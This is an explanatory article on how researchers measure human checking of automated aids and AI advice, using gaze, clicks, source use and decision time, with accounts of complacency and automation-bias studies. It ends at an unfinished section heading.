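# Measuring how people check automated aids: gaze, clicks, source use and decision time

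## Complacency, missed aid errors and how checking is recorded

An automated aid is any system that monitors, diagnoses, recommends or answers for a person, such as a cockpit alarm or a language model that answers medical questions. Aids sometimes fail, and users often miss the failure even when the information that would expose it is easily available. Most researchers who study these misses record what the user decided. Others record where the user looked before deciding, which readings or web pages they opened, and how long they took. These records can help test an obvious explanation, that people miss an aid's errors because they check too little.

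In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that a passenger could claim the reduced fare afterwards, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Out-Law News reports that the reply gave a limit of 90 days from the ticket's issue and linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out claims made after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the refund, but did not get it.

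Two travellers, Ruth and Omar, might receive that same reply. Ruth books at once. Omar opens the link, skims the page and then books as well. Both later lose the refund. An outcome measure, which records the decision itself, gives them the same score because both followed wrong advice. A process measure, which records what each did before deciding, shows that only Omar opened the page. This difference matters for preventing the error, because a more prominent link might have helped Ruth, but Omar had already found the link and needed a clearer page.

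### Errors that available information would have prevented

The linked page is an example of raw data, which is information the user can consult independently of the aid to see whether the aid is right. In a control room, the raw data might be the gauges behind an alarm. Checking, or verification, means consulting raw data or outside sources to test the aid's output before acting on it.

The psychologist Linda Skitka distinguished two errors people make with an automated aid. In an omission error, a person fails to act on a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation from the aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map, and they had to press a button at each of 100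 events. Half the students had an aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. Skitka had told these students that the aid could err and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Those twelve events were critical trials, in which the aid fails and the researcher scores whether the user detects the failure. Skitka counted an omission error only when the student pressed nothing, since even a wrong button showed some awareness of the event. A commission error was any response that matched the aid's wrong instruction. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students who faced the same events without an aid. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. All of these were missed aid errors, because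 the correct information was on the screen throughout.

The scores don't show whether the students looked at the gauge. Under Skitka's definition, a person makes a commission error by following the aid either without verifying it or after seeing a contrary reading. This made the results of a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, hard to interpret. Skitka told some of them that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. The order to verify made no reliable difference (3.31 commission errors out of six, against 3.84), and neither did the word "Verify" printed beside each instruction. The students may have ignored the order, or they may have obeyed it, glanced at the gauge and still followed the aid, and the button presses would be the same in both cases.

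Skitka next wrote scenarios that stated the reliability of the aid and of the gauges side by side, as percentages, so that nobody had to look for the contrary information. This ruled out failure to look for that information as a cause of errors, but it made the task much less natural. Recording looks or clicks would have kept the original task and given some indication of why each student made the error.

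### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers often call the underlying behaviour automation bias or complacency, but they use neither term consistently. Automation bias usually means using an aid's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of information. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review of the experimental work, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found no agreed definition of complacency, but they did find three features common to many definitions. A person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some standard or optimal rate, and performs observably worse as a result, usually by missing a malfunction.

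The third feature makes it hard to test whether sparse checking explains missed errors. If behaviour counts as complacent only once it has led to a miss, complacency goes with misses by definition. It is cleaner to leave out the consequence and define complacency as monitoring or checking less than a stated standard requires. Experiments can then test whether complacent people miss more errors. One proposal derives the standard from how often an ideal observer would sample each instrument.

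Skitka used "complacency" in yet another sense, for a general slackness that would appear with or without an aid. Her report could therefore conclude from the first experiment that automation bias does not come from complacency, because students without the aid hardly missed anything. The same result looks like a clear case of complacency in Parasuraman and Manzey's sense, but confirming that would require a record of how often the students looked at the gauges, and nobody kept one.

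Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both. They say complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention. They report that it affects both novices and experts and that simple practice does not remove it. They also conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's second experiment fits that conclusion only loosely, because students who had a lesson on omission and commission errors made fewer commission errors than the others. They still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions.

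### What decisions leave out

Research on AI advice has mostly kept to decisions. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe the usual measures. The simplest is agreement, the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the aid's. It cannot tell a person who followed the aid from one who would have given that answer anyway. Switch fraction gets round this by asking for an answer before the advice appears and then counting how often people change to the aid's answer. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

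$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Someone who first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 55 has moved 15 of the 20 points, a weight of 0.75.

It is now common to ask people for their own answer before showing them the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tested whether people rely on AI when it is right and not when it is wrong, and 20 of them used this kind of step-by-step procedure. The design isolates the influence of the advice but does not show how the advice came to have that influence. A weight of 0.75, which means the person moved three quarters of the way towards the advice, could come from someone who checked the figure against a good source or from someone who did not check it at all.

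This problem is worst when the aid is accurate. Raees and Papangelis point out that people who accept everything a highly accurate system recommends will score well until it errs, although they are merely complying with it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest also tracking source clicks and follow-up questions, because little verification combined with heavy reliance may be a warning sign even when the standard measures look good. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, similarly argue that outcome measures cannot separate reasoned reliance from blind compliance. They add that a conversation with a language model runs over many turns, so an error that surfaces in the finished work is hard to trace back to the moment when the user let it through.

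Studies of people using AI systems that could give them false information rarely examine whether people doubt or check an answer before relying on it. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review such studies and separate skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification and reliance. All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. Many of the interventions were meant to make people doubt or check, yet the researchers often inferred a change in doubt or checking from a change in the final decision. Blanchard and colleagues call decision accuracy only an indirect proxy for either.

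Outcome measures are still needed. A person who knows the airline's rules by heart has no need to open the page, and someone who rarely checks a very reliable aid may be using their time sensibly. Only the decision on a critical trial can show that an error got through. Liu and colleagues score overreliance by how much planted misinformation ends up in participants' final answers, then look for the behaviour that goes with it.

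### Four families of record

Gaze is the most detailed record of checking. An eye tracker films the eyes and estimates many times a second where on the display they point. Software then groups these estimates into fixations, which are brief pauses during which a person takes in most visual information, and the rapid jumps between them. The researcher draws areas of interest on the display, such as the outline of a single gauge, then counts the fixations inside each area and adds up the time the eyes spend there, called dwell time. These measures can show that a pilot's eyes rested on the altimeter for, say, 0.4 seconds before the pilot accepted an instruction, but researchers can only infer that the pilot read the altitude. People can fixate the reading that contradicts the aid without taking it in, which researchers call looking without seeing. They can also sometimes notice a large or moving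 signal from the corner of the eye without fixating it.

A cheaper method hides each raw reading until the user clicks to uncover it, and the software logs every click. If a reading stayed covered, the user cannot have read it on that occasion, so a missing click is strong evidence that the user did not check it. A click is much weaker evidence of a check, because the user may have uncovered the number and misunderstood it. Clicking also takes more effort than glancing, which may itself discourage checking.

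With chatbots and search tools, the raw data usually come from outside the aid, and researchers log which cited sources a user opens and what the user searches for. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a proposed protocol for testing what people learn from AI fact-checking tools, Trattner (2026) asks researchers to distinguish choosing a source card provided by the experimenter from verifying a claim on the open web. Open-web verification demands much more of the user, who has to decide what to search for and whom to believe. Logs of user activity also miss some checks. The browser extension that Liu and colleagues used could register that a participant had switched away from the chatbot's window, a sign of turning to another tool, but it would not record a search on a phone or a check against memory.

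The last measure is decision time, which runs from the appearance of the aid's output to the user's acceptance or rejection of it. Almost any software can record it without extra equipment, but it is the least informative measure of what the user did. Forty seconds might be spent on careful comparison, slow reading or a distraction such as a text message. Liu and colleagues logged any three seconds without input as idleness, which can include both close reading and absence from the room. Trattner warns that time alone does not establish mental engagement, and recommends reporting it alongside accuracy and separating the time to a first judgement from the time to the final one.

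Blanchard and colleagues distinguish attempted from successful verification, and this distinction applies to all four families of measures. The records capture attempts more or less completely, but researchers have to measure success another way, such as by asking participants about the source's content.

### Description, association and prediction

Suppose travellers ask the airline's chatbot ten questions. Each reply links to the relevant policy, and only the tenth reply is wrong. A log of the links they open could support three claims of increasing strength.

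A study could report that travellers opened the link for three replies in ten. This describes their behaviour, and with a standard for comparison it may be enough to call them complacent, but we can't yet infer anything about errors from it.

Travellers who opened the tenth link were less likely to fall for the tenth reply. This association doesn't show that opening the page protected them, because they may have opened it when they were already suspicious. A traveller who finds a 90-day refund suspiciously generous opens the link for that reason, and might have held off booking without opening it. Gaze has the same problem, since people look longer at a gauge that already looks odd. On a critical trial, noticing the failure can lead to extra checking as well as result from it.

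The strongest of the three claims is that behaviour on earlier trials predicts a later miss. Travellers who opened few of the first nine links were more likely to accept the tenth reply. Only this claim is about prediction in the strict sense, because the miss came after the checking and so cannot have prompted it. But careful people may both open more links and read replies more sceptically, in which case opening links is a sign of care and does not itself reduce misses. Trattner makes the general point that an association which persists after statistical adjustment still does not identify a cause, or show that the measure would predict anything for new people or new claims. To show that it would, a researcher has to derive the rule from one group and test it on another.

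To identify causes, researchers must change the checking itself, for instance by making a random half of the travellers open each link before they can book. Even then, a compulsory click doesn't prove that the traveller read anything, and Trattner makes the same point about required steps in general. Prediction also needs many participants, because a design with one critical trial records only one hit or miss per person. Adding more failures may not be a good way to reduce the number of participants, since people who have caught one of the aid's errors may check it quite differently afterwards.

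## How much checking is enough: the optimal-sampling standard

A researcher can't say that someone checks an aid too little without knowing roughly how much checking would have been enough. The usual starting point is a set of experiments that the psychologist John Senders ran in the 1950s and 1960s on how people watch several instruments at once. The participants watched the raw data directly, without an aid, which makes the right rate of looking easier to work out.

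### Senders's dials

In the first experiment, five undergraduates watched four dials with randomly moving pointers for an hour a day over 30 days, pressing a key whenever a pointer crossed a set value. A camera filmed samples of their eye movements. The pointers differed in bandwidth, the highest frequency at which a signal varies, measured in hertz (cycles per second). Pointers with higher bandwidth moved back and forth more quickly.

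Senders borrowed a prediction from communication engineering. According to the sampling theorem, anyone who reads a signal at least twice per cycle of its highest frequency has enough readings to reconstruct all of it. An ideal observer of a dial with a bandwidth of $W$ hertz therefore needs

$$\text{looks per second} = 2W$$

If a dial varies at up to 0.05 hertz, its fastest cycle takes 20 seconds, so the observer needs to look at it once every 10 seconds. If it varies at up to 0.48 hertz, the observer needs to look almost once a second.

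The undergraduates came close to this standard. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) report in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* that the line best fitting the undergraduates' behaviour was 0.05 + 2.44*W* looks a second, and that the correlation between bandwidth and looking was 0.98.

A later series fitted the rule less well. In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) trained five high-school students for about ten hours on six dials, with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 hertz. They wanted the panel to fill the students' time. The rule required 2.4 looks a second for the whole panel, and a person can manage at most 2.5, because each look takes about 0.4 seconds, including the move between dials. The students again looked more often at the faster dials, but the slope of the line was 1.34 instead of 2. They looked at the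 fastest dial about 0.82 times a second, where the rule required 0.96, and at the slowest 0.22 times, where it required only 0.06. These figures include an estimate of consecutive looks at the same dial, which the film could not separate. Without that estimate the slope is about 0.6, the figure that later researchers use for comparison.

Senders and colleagues suspected that the students forgot the readings of the slow dials during the long gaps and looked back early to refresh their memory. The researchers also thought the signals were too predictable. When two of the students watched less regular signals, the slope moved closer to 2.

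An equipment fault left the fastest dial dead while the camera was recording one student. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second and 9 times in the third, and by the tenth minute she had stopped looking at it. She looked at the other five dials more instead. This suggests that people might also quickly stop checking an aid that never seems to fail.

### What people look at

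The 2*W* rule gives an average rate of looking, regardless of the pointer's position. But the closer a pointer was to its limit when someone last looked, the sooner they should look again. Senders had no synchronised record of where the students looked and where the pointers were, so he couldn't tell whether the students did this.

Eisma and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, repeated the six-dial task with 86 students and an eye tracker that took 2,000 readings a second. Each student watched seven 90-second videos and pressed the spacebar whenever any pointer crossed its threshold. On average, how much they looked at a dial was nearly proportional to its bandwidth, and their glance rates had a correlation of 0.99 with the earlier results. But they were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away, so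 they were not following a fixed schedule. The students also looked more often at fast pointers, whether the pointers were moving towards the threshold or away from it.

The position of the dials also affected where the students looked. With the two fastest dials in the middle of the panel, the slope was 1.00. With those dials in opposite corners, it fell to 0.44, and the students looked at the slowest dial, now in the middle, about twice as often as before. The slowest dial was easier to look at there, but no more informative. A researcher who counts looks at a badly placed gauge could therefore blame complacency for a low count that is due to the effort of looking.

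A pointer's speed can draw a person's gaze only if they first detect the movement from the corner of the eye. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested how much this detection contributes to the link between bandwidth and looking. Thirty-three students watched one-minute versions of the videos, once normally and once through a circular window that followed their gaze and hid the other dials. The window cut the slope from 0.47 to 0.095, and the share of crossings they detected fell from 46.8% to 31.1%. Much of the link therefore seems to come from salience, meaning how much something stands out, rather than from a learned expectation about each dial. Practice might change this. Senders's participants trained for hours, while these students had one minute with each arrangement. Even with the window, their attention shifted somewhat towards the faster dials during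 that minute.

This is a problem for monitoring aids, because many of their failures are not salient. An alarm that fails to sound, for example, produces no movement for the user to notice. The six dials in the Delft experiments were also equally important, so the results can't show whether people look more often where a miss would have worse consequences.

### Misses at the best possible rate

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used the sampling approach to criticise how researchers had been identifying complacency. An operator with several displays has to divide a limited number of looks among them. Even the best division leaves gaps, and the operator will miss a failure that starts and ends within one. A missed failure therefore does not show that the operator looked too little. To show that, a researcher has to work out the best rate of looking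 and find that the operator looked less often than that.

Suppose an operator's other duties make one brief look every 10 seconds the best rate for checking a display, and a fault indicator appears there for 4 seconds at an unpredictable moment. The operator will catch 40% of these faults and miss 60%, even when looking at the best rate. Looking every 4 seconds would catch them all but leave less time for the other displays. Senders and colleagues had made a related point using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. When two instruments need checking at the same moment, one has to wait, so some chance of a miss remains however well the person allocates attention.

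*Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour* (Moray, 2003) calls monitoring at the best rate "eutactic", from the Greek for well ordered. An operator who samples less than that is complacent, and one who samples more is sceptical. If 2*W* were the right standard, Senders's high-school students would have been complacent about the fastest dial and sceptical about the slowest in the same session. Complacency in this sense describes how someone treats a particular display, which may differ from how they treat another.

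Moray and Inagaki also objected on moral grounds that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their objection.

The Delft data give some idea of how often people miss an event despite looking. De Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, examined 52,627 threshold crossings in data from the same 86 students. They recorded whether the student looked at the dial within half a second before or after each crossing, and whether the student pressed the spacebar in that period. Students detected 60.8% of the crossings they looked at and 28.4% of those they did not. Looking and detection correlated at 0.31 for single crossings and 0.78 across students,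 so students who looked at more of the crossings also tended to detect more.

Yet students had looked at the dial around the right time in just over half of the crossings they missed (13,445 of 26,580). More looking could have prevented at most the other half of the misses. This split is rough, because a look could end before the pointer crossed, and a correct but late press counted as a miss. The 28.4% is also uncertain. Students used one spacebar for all six dials, and crossings came about once a second, so a press meant for one dial could count as a detection on another.

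The correlation of 0.78 is strong, but it does not show that looking predicts later detection, because the looks and presses came from the same moments. De Winter and colleagues leave prediction of future performance to later research. The link may also weaken in harder tasks. Eisma (2021) later studied simulated air traffic and automated cars in *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction* and concluded that gaze indicates performance best in simple tasks like watching dials.

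### What a check is worth

The bandwidth rule doesn't apply directly to an aid that fails rarely. Suppose a navigation system gives the correct position for 500 hours and then gives a wrong one. If we treat the failure as a signal with a frequency of once in 500 hours, the rule requires a look every 250 hours, which is useless. If we treat it as an abrupt jump, the signal has no upper frequency limit and the rule requires continuous looking. Neither calculation includes the consequences of a wrong position.

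Senders and colleagues had already suggested a better approach. Most people who watch instruments want to know whether a value has gone out of limits, not to reconstruct the signal. They should look once the probability of trouble exceeds a threshold set by the penalties for looking and for missing a problem. Jaime Carbonell later built a similar model, which Eisma and colleagues describe. The risk attached to each instrument is the penalty for exceeding its limit times the probability of exceeding it. That probability grows with the time since the last look. The best strategy is to look next at the instrument with the highest risk.

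For an aid that gives separate outputs, such as diagnoses or answers, a simple version of this reasoning is to check when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the aid is wrong, $d$ is the chance that a check reveals the error if there is one, $L$ is the loss avoided by catching it, and $c$ is the cost of checking. Suppose an aid is wrong 2% of the time, a check reveals 80% of its errors, and catching an error saves 30 minutes of work. The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.80 × 30 minutes, or 0.48 minutes, so a check is worth making if it takes less than about 29 seconds. If the only check takes two minutes, the user should skip it, and by this standard the wrong answers the user then accepts, about one in every 50, are not due to complacency.

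The answer depends heavily on reliability. With the other two figures unchanged, the limits are:

| Chance that the aid is wrong | Longest check worth making |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2 minutes 24 seconds |
| 5% | 1 minute 12 seconds |
| 2% | 29 seconds |
| 1% | 14 seconds |
| 0.1% | 1.4 seconds |

At an error rate of 0.1%, almost no check is worthwhile unless the stakes are higher. If the error would waste 50 hours instead of 30 minutes, a check of up to 2 minutes 24 seconds is again worthwhile.

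When an aid runs continuously, the user has to decide how often to check it. Suppose that faults occur at an average rate $\lambda$, that each costs $k$ per second until someone finds it, and that a check costs $c$ and always finds the fault. With a check every $T$ seconds, a fault lasts $T/2$ seconds on average before discovery. If faults are rare compared with checks, the total cost per second is about $c/T + \lambda kT/2$, which is lowest when

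$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda k}}$$

If a check takes 5 seconds, faults occur once every ten hours, and each fault wastes one second of work for every second it continues, the best interval between checks is 10 minutes. If faults become ten times rarer, the best interval increases to about 32 minutes. Greater reliability justifies less frequent checking, but the interval grows much more slowly than the reliability.

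All these calculations depend on the aid's error rate, which users rarely know. Someone who makes the 80% check on 50 answers from an aid that is wrong 2% of the time has about a 45% chance of finding no errors, and might conclude that the aid is perfect. Checking also shows users how reliable the aid is, a benefit the simple rule leaves out. Someone who stops checking may not learn that the aid has got worse. For both reasons, it makes sense to check somewhat more than the simple rule implies, at least with a new or recently changed aid.

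*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best sampling strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task and finds that, unlike under the simple rule, it does not depend on how reliable the automation is. When the researchers applied their model to earlier data, people with consistently reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have but improved over time, which the researchers considered inconsistent with complacency. The simple rule would recommend less checking for these people than for users of an unreliable aid. The same record of looks could therefore count as complacent under one model and eutactic under the other, so researchers have to justify the standard they use.

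### The "folk model" dispute

In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel rejected complacency as a scientific explanation. They called it a folk model, meaning an everyday notion that sounds explanatory but doesn't specify a mechanism. People define complacency as overconfidence or self-satisfaction, but those labels need just as much explaining. The idea is also hard to refute, because after an accident an investigator can attribute almost any missed signal to complacency.

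Accident statistics give some support to this worry. Aerossurance, a consultancy, reports that the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classified track-worker accidents and near misses back to 2005, and "complacency and over familiarity" appeared in 75% of them. The consultancy also asks whether investigators were using complacency as a convenient label. We can learn little from the 75% figure without knowing how often the same behaviour occurs on days without an accident.

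In *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended several concepts that Dekker and colleagues had attacked. They argued that many experiments support these concepts, and that researchers can measure them separately and use them to make falsifiable predictions.

The critics are right about accidents blamed on complacency when nobody has a record of what the operator looked at. Their objection that such a claim can't be refuted mostly doesn't apply to Moray's definition. A researcher who sets the required rate in advance and then counts looks can find that an operator who missed a failure was not complacent. So can a researcher who lists the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis and records which ones the operator opened. The objection that "complacency" only relabels what was observed still has some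 merit. If an operator looked half as often as the standard requires, calling the operator complacent repeats that finding without explaining it.

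## Watching gauges for automation failures

Much of the evidence that people become complacent about automation comes from the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simplified flight simulation that NASA published in 1992. Participants do several jobs on one screen, such as keeping a drifting cursor on a target with a joystick and pumping fuel between tanks to keep two main tanks at the right level. An automated aid watches four engine gauges, whose pointers move within a normal range until a malfunction pushes one outside it. The aid sometimes misses a malfunction, and the participant then has to spot it and press a key. The gauges, which are the raw data, stay in view throughout. Researchers still use the battery, and the version described in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* lets them vary the aid's reliability during a session.

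In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two experiments with 40 people in 30-minute sessions. For some participants, the automated aid caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. People with the constant aid detected 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while people with the variable aid detected 82%. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. Other participants, who had only the gauges to watch, caught nearly every malfunction, however reliable the aid was.

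So people were able to see the malfunctions, but missed them when they had other work to do and an aid that behaved consistently. The 82% also shows that good detection was possible even with all three tasks. But Parasuraman and colleagues did not record where anyone looked. They inferred complacency from the misses, so the experiment can't show whether complacency explains them. Participants with the constant aid may have rarely looked at the gauges, or they may have looked about as often as the others but taken in less because they were thinking about the cursor.

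### Putting the gauges in front of the eyes

The gauges usually sit in a corner of the screen, away from the tracking task, which needs almost continuous attention. In *Effects of Display Superimposition on Monitoring of Automation*, Duley and colleagues (1997) tested whether people miss malfunctions simply because their eyes are on the cursor. They laid the gauges over the tracking task so that people following the cursor would also have their eyes on the gauges, but the deficit in detecting malfunctions was unchanged.

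This result counts against the simplest explanation for why people miss an aid's errors, which is that they are looking somewhere else. It fits much better with the idea that they look without seeing. It isn't quite decisive, because the overlay only guarantees that the eyes are near the gauges. Someone might still need to fixate a particular pointer to notice that it has moved out of range.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, recorded eye movements in the same battery. They told participants in which circumstances the aid was less reliable. These participants seemed to divide their looks more effectively and detected considerably more of the aid's failures, with no apparent loss of trust in it. But people who know when an aid is likely to fail may also be readier to recognise a failure when they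 look, so better scanning may not explain the whole improvement in detection.

### How looking changes with an alarm's reliability

The most detailed gaze record from the battery comes from a Berlin study, *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014). It divided 65 engineering students into five groups of 13. One group watched the gauges without help. The others had a red warning light that never gave a false alarm but came on for only 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75% of malfunctions, depending on the group. The light did not show which gauge was at fault, so students still had to check the gauges after a warning. They knew that the alarm was imperfect but not how often it failed. Students worked for three ten-minute blocks, each with 16 malfunctions, and had ten seconds to respond to each malfunction.

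An eye tracker took 120 readings a second. Onnasch and colleagues drew one area of interest around each of the three tasks and calculated each area's share of total fixation time. This measure can show that a student moved attention from tracking to the gauges, but not which of the four gauges the student looked at.

Students with the two most reliable alarms spent relatively little time on the gauges, and this hardly changed over the half hour. Students with the 75% alarm spent somewhat more, also at a steady level. The least reliable alarm still caught more than two thirds of malfunctions, but by this measure the students who had it behaved like those without an alarm. In both groups, the share of time they spent on the gauges rose from block to block.

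The rise occurred only while the warning light was off. Once the light came on, students in every group turned to the gauges, and the alarm's reliability had no clear effect on how long they looked. Researchers distinguish reliance, which is taking an alarm's silence as a sign that all is well, from compliance, which is responding when the alarm sounds. A study of omission errors therefore has to separate quiet periods from alarm periods, because a whole-session average mixes the two.

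Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, also give the share of the alarm's misses that the students caught. With 13 students in each group, the percentages correspond to these counts:

| Malfunctions the alarm reported | Unreported malfunctions the students caught | All malfunctions caught by student and alarm together |
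|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 73% | 73% |
| 68.75% | 75% (146 of 195) | 91% |
| 75% | 71% (110 of 156) | 92% |
| 87.5% | 58% (45 of 78) | 93% |
| 93.75% | 51% (20 of 39) | 96% |

The middle column is weak evidence that too little checking leads to misses. Students with the worst alarm looked at the gauges about as much as those without one and caught about the same share of malfunctions. Students with better alarms looked less and caught a smaller share. However, the decline from 75% to 51% was not statistically significant, and the 51% is a rough figure because the best alarm missed only three malfunctions per student. These comparisons are also between groups, so they don't show that, among students with the same alarm, those who looked more at the gauges caught more.

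The students with the best alarm probably did not check too little, either. They overlooked about half of the malfunctions that it missed, but that was only about one and a half each in half an hour. Students with the worst alarm looked more and still overlooked nearly four each. The extra looking also hurt their tracking. They tracked the target more accurately than any other group in the first block, but then became less accurate while everyone else improved. By the third block, all five groups were about equally accurate.

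Looking more does not always improve detection. Onnasch and colleagues describe an experiment, published in 2005 by Christopher Wickens and others, in which people controlled simulated drones with an alarm that missed 40% of events. These participants looked at the monitored task more than people without an alarm did, but performed worse on it. Something other than too little looking must have caused at least part of their worse performance.

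### What people believe and what they have at stake

The Berlin students underestimated the reliability of their alarms, so overestimating the aid does not explain their reduced checking. After the second block, they put the reliability of the 93.75% alarm at 87% on average and that of the 87.5% alarm at 80%. The students in Skitka's first experiment also thought their aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, yet they missed far more of the unannounced events than students without an aid. If people had based their checking only on their estimate of the aid's reliability, underestimating it should have made them check more than necessary.

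The students may have had too little reason to care. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants they would have to answer for their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors. As with Skitka's order to verify, the decision scores alone can't show whether accountability made people check more often or take a contrary reading more seriously.

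### Several automated displays at once

Many operators supervise more than one aid and have to decide which needs watching. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Each person did the task under both high and low workload while an eye tracker recorded their gaze.

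The participants spread their attention fairly evenly over the three displays for the whole experiment, which is hard to reconcile with efficient sampling. If events were equally frequent and equally serious on each display, then under the square-root rule for continuous monitoring, people would look at the 70% display about 2.4 times as often as the 95% one. Foroughi and colleagues suggest that people by default trust a system as a whole rather than judging each part separately. People may also find it hard to learn which display is least reliable while watching all three.

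Detection changed little with a display's reliability, as we would expect if people looked at the displays equally often and each look was equally effective. But participants overlooked the aid's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Unlike a miss, a false alarm alerts the user to something specific to check. The average looking rate over a session can't capture this difference, because people can look at a display equally often in both cases and still look at the wrong moment to catch the miss.

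Real aids often fail much less frequently. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 people supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants correctly identified the miss, and 67% the false alarm.

With so few failures, participants have little chance to learn from one and become more careful before the next. The design therefore resembles using a very reliable aid at work more closely than the task battery does. It also leaves only two critical trials per person, so the researchers had to compare people who detected a failure with people who did not.

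People who detected the failures had longer dwell times on the centre feed and looked at it more often than those who missed them. Those who detected the false alarm also had a more complex scan pattern during the two minutes centred on the failure than those who overlooked it.

### Measuring the complexity of a scan

A scan is complex when it is hard to predict where the eyes will go next. One common measure is gaze transition entropy. Three of the researchers from the near-perfect study also worked on Devlin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scan-based eye tracking measures are predictive of workload transition performance*, which defines it as

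$$H_t = -\sum_i p_i \sum_j p_{ij} \log_2 p_{ij}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of eye movements that arrive at area $i$, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that someone looking at area $i$ moves next to area $j$. Dividing the result by the base-2 logarithm of the number of areas makes displays with different numbers of areas comparable.

Suppose someone watches three feeds and always looks from left to centre to right and back to left. Each move is certain given the last one, so the entropy is 0. If the person chooses at random between the other two feeds each time, every move carries one bit of uncertainty, and dividing by log₂ 3 for the three feeds gives an entropy of about 0.63. If the person returns to the centre after every look at a side feed and picks the next side at random, only half the moves are uncertain, and the same division gives about 0.32.

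All three people might look the same number of times. The one with an entropy of 0, who scans regularly from left to right, gives every feed equal attention and never leaves one for long, which could be an excellent way to watch for rare failures. The measure therefore describes the order in which people look, not how much they check. A related measure, stationary gaze entropy, uses only the shares $p_i$ and shows how evenly people distribute their looks. The left-to-right scan gets the highest possible score on that measure.

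Devlin and colleagues read high transition entropy as a sign of less efficient scanning, which makes it less obvious why the people who caught the false alarm had the more complex pattern. Unpredictable looking may have helped them come across the error. Or they may have already noticed something odd and looked back and forth between the feeds to investigate.

Other demands also change transition entropy. In *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, Cui, Sato and colleagues applied the same formula to students using the task battery with a 70% reliable aid. Average entropy was 0.23 when tracking was easy and 0.19 when it was hard, because the harder task held the eyes in place. Entropy was higher among students who received more radio messages. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026) analyzed data from that experiment further in *Gaze transition entropy and automation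 trust in a multitasking workspace*, and found that eye movements were more random among people who trusted the aid's performance more. High entropy is therefore not a reliable sign that someone distrusts the aid.

### Did the gaze difference come first?

The two-minute window in the near-perfect study is a problem for predicting detection because it covers about a minute before the failure and a minute after it. The more complex scans may therefore include extra looks that people made because they had already noticed the false alarm. Longer dwell on the centre feed could have the same cause if they noticed the problem there.

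In the same study, trust ratings fell among people who detected the failures and rose among those who did not. Catching an error is a good reason to trust an aid less, so the later ratings don't show that low trust had made people vigilant. Detection may likewise have caused some or all of the gaze difference.

Splitting the window at the moment of failure would help. If people who detected the failure already scanned differently in the minute before, the failure can't have caused the difference. In a drone-control task with naval flight students, Devlin and colleagues found that stationary gaze entropy was a significant predictor of performance whether the workload rose slowly or quickly. But they calculated each gaze measure over the same full session as the performance it was meant to predict, so the result doesn't show that someone's earlier gaze could warn a supervisor that the person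 is about to miss an error.

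## Cross-checking fault diagnoses in a simulated life-support system

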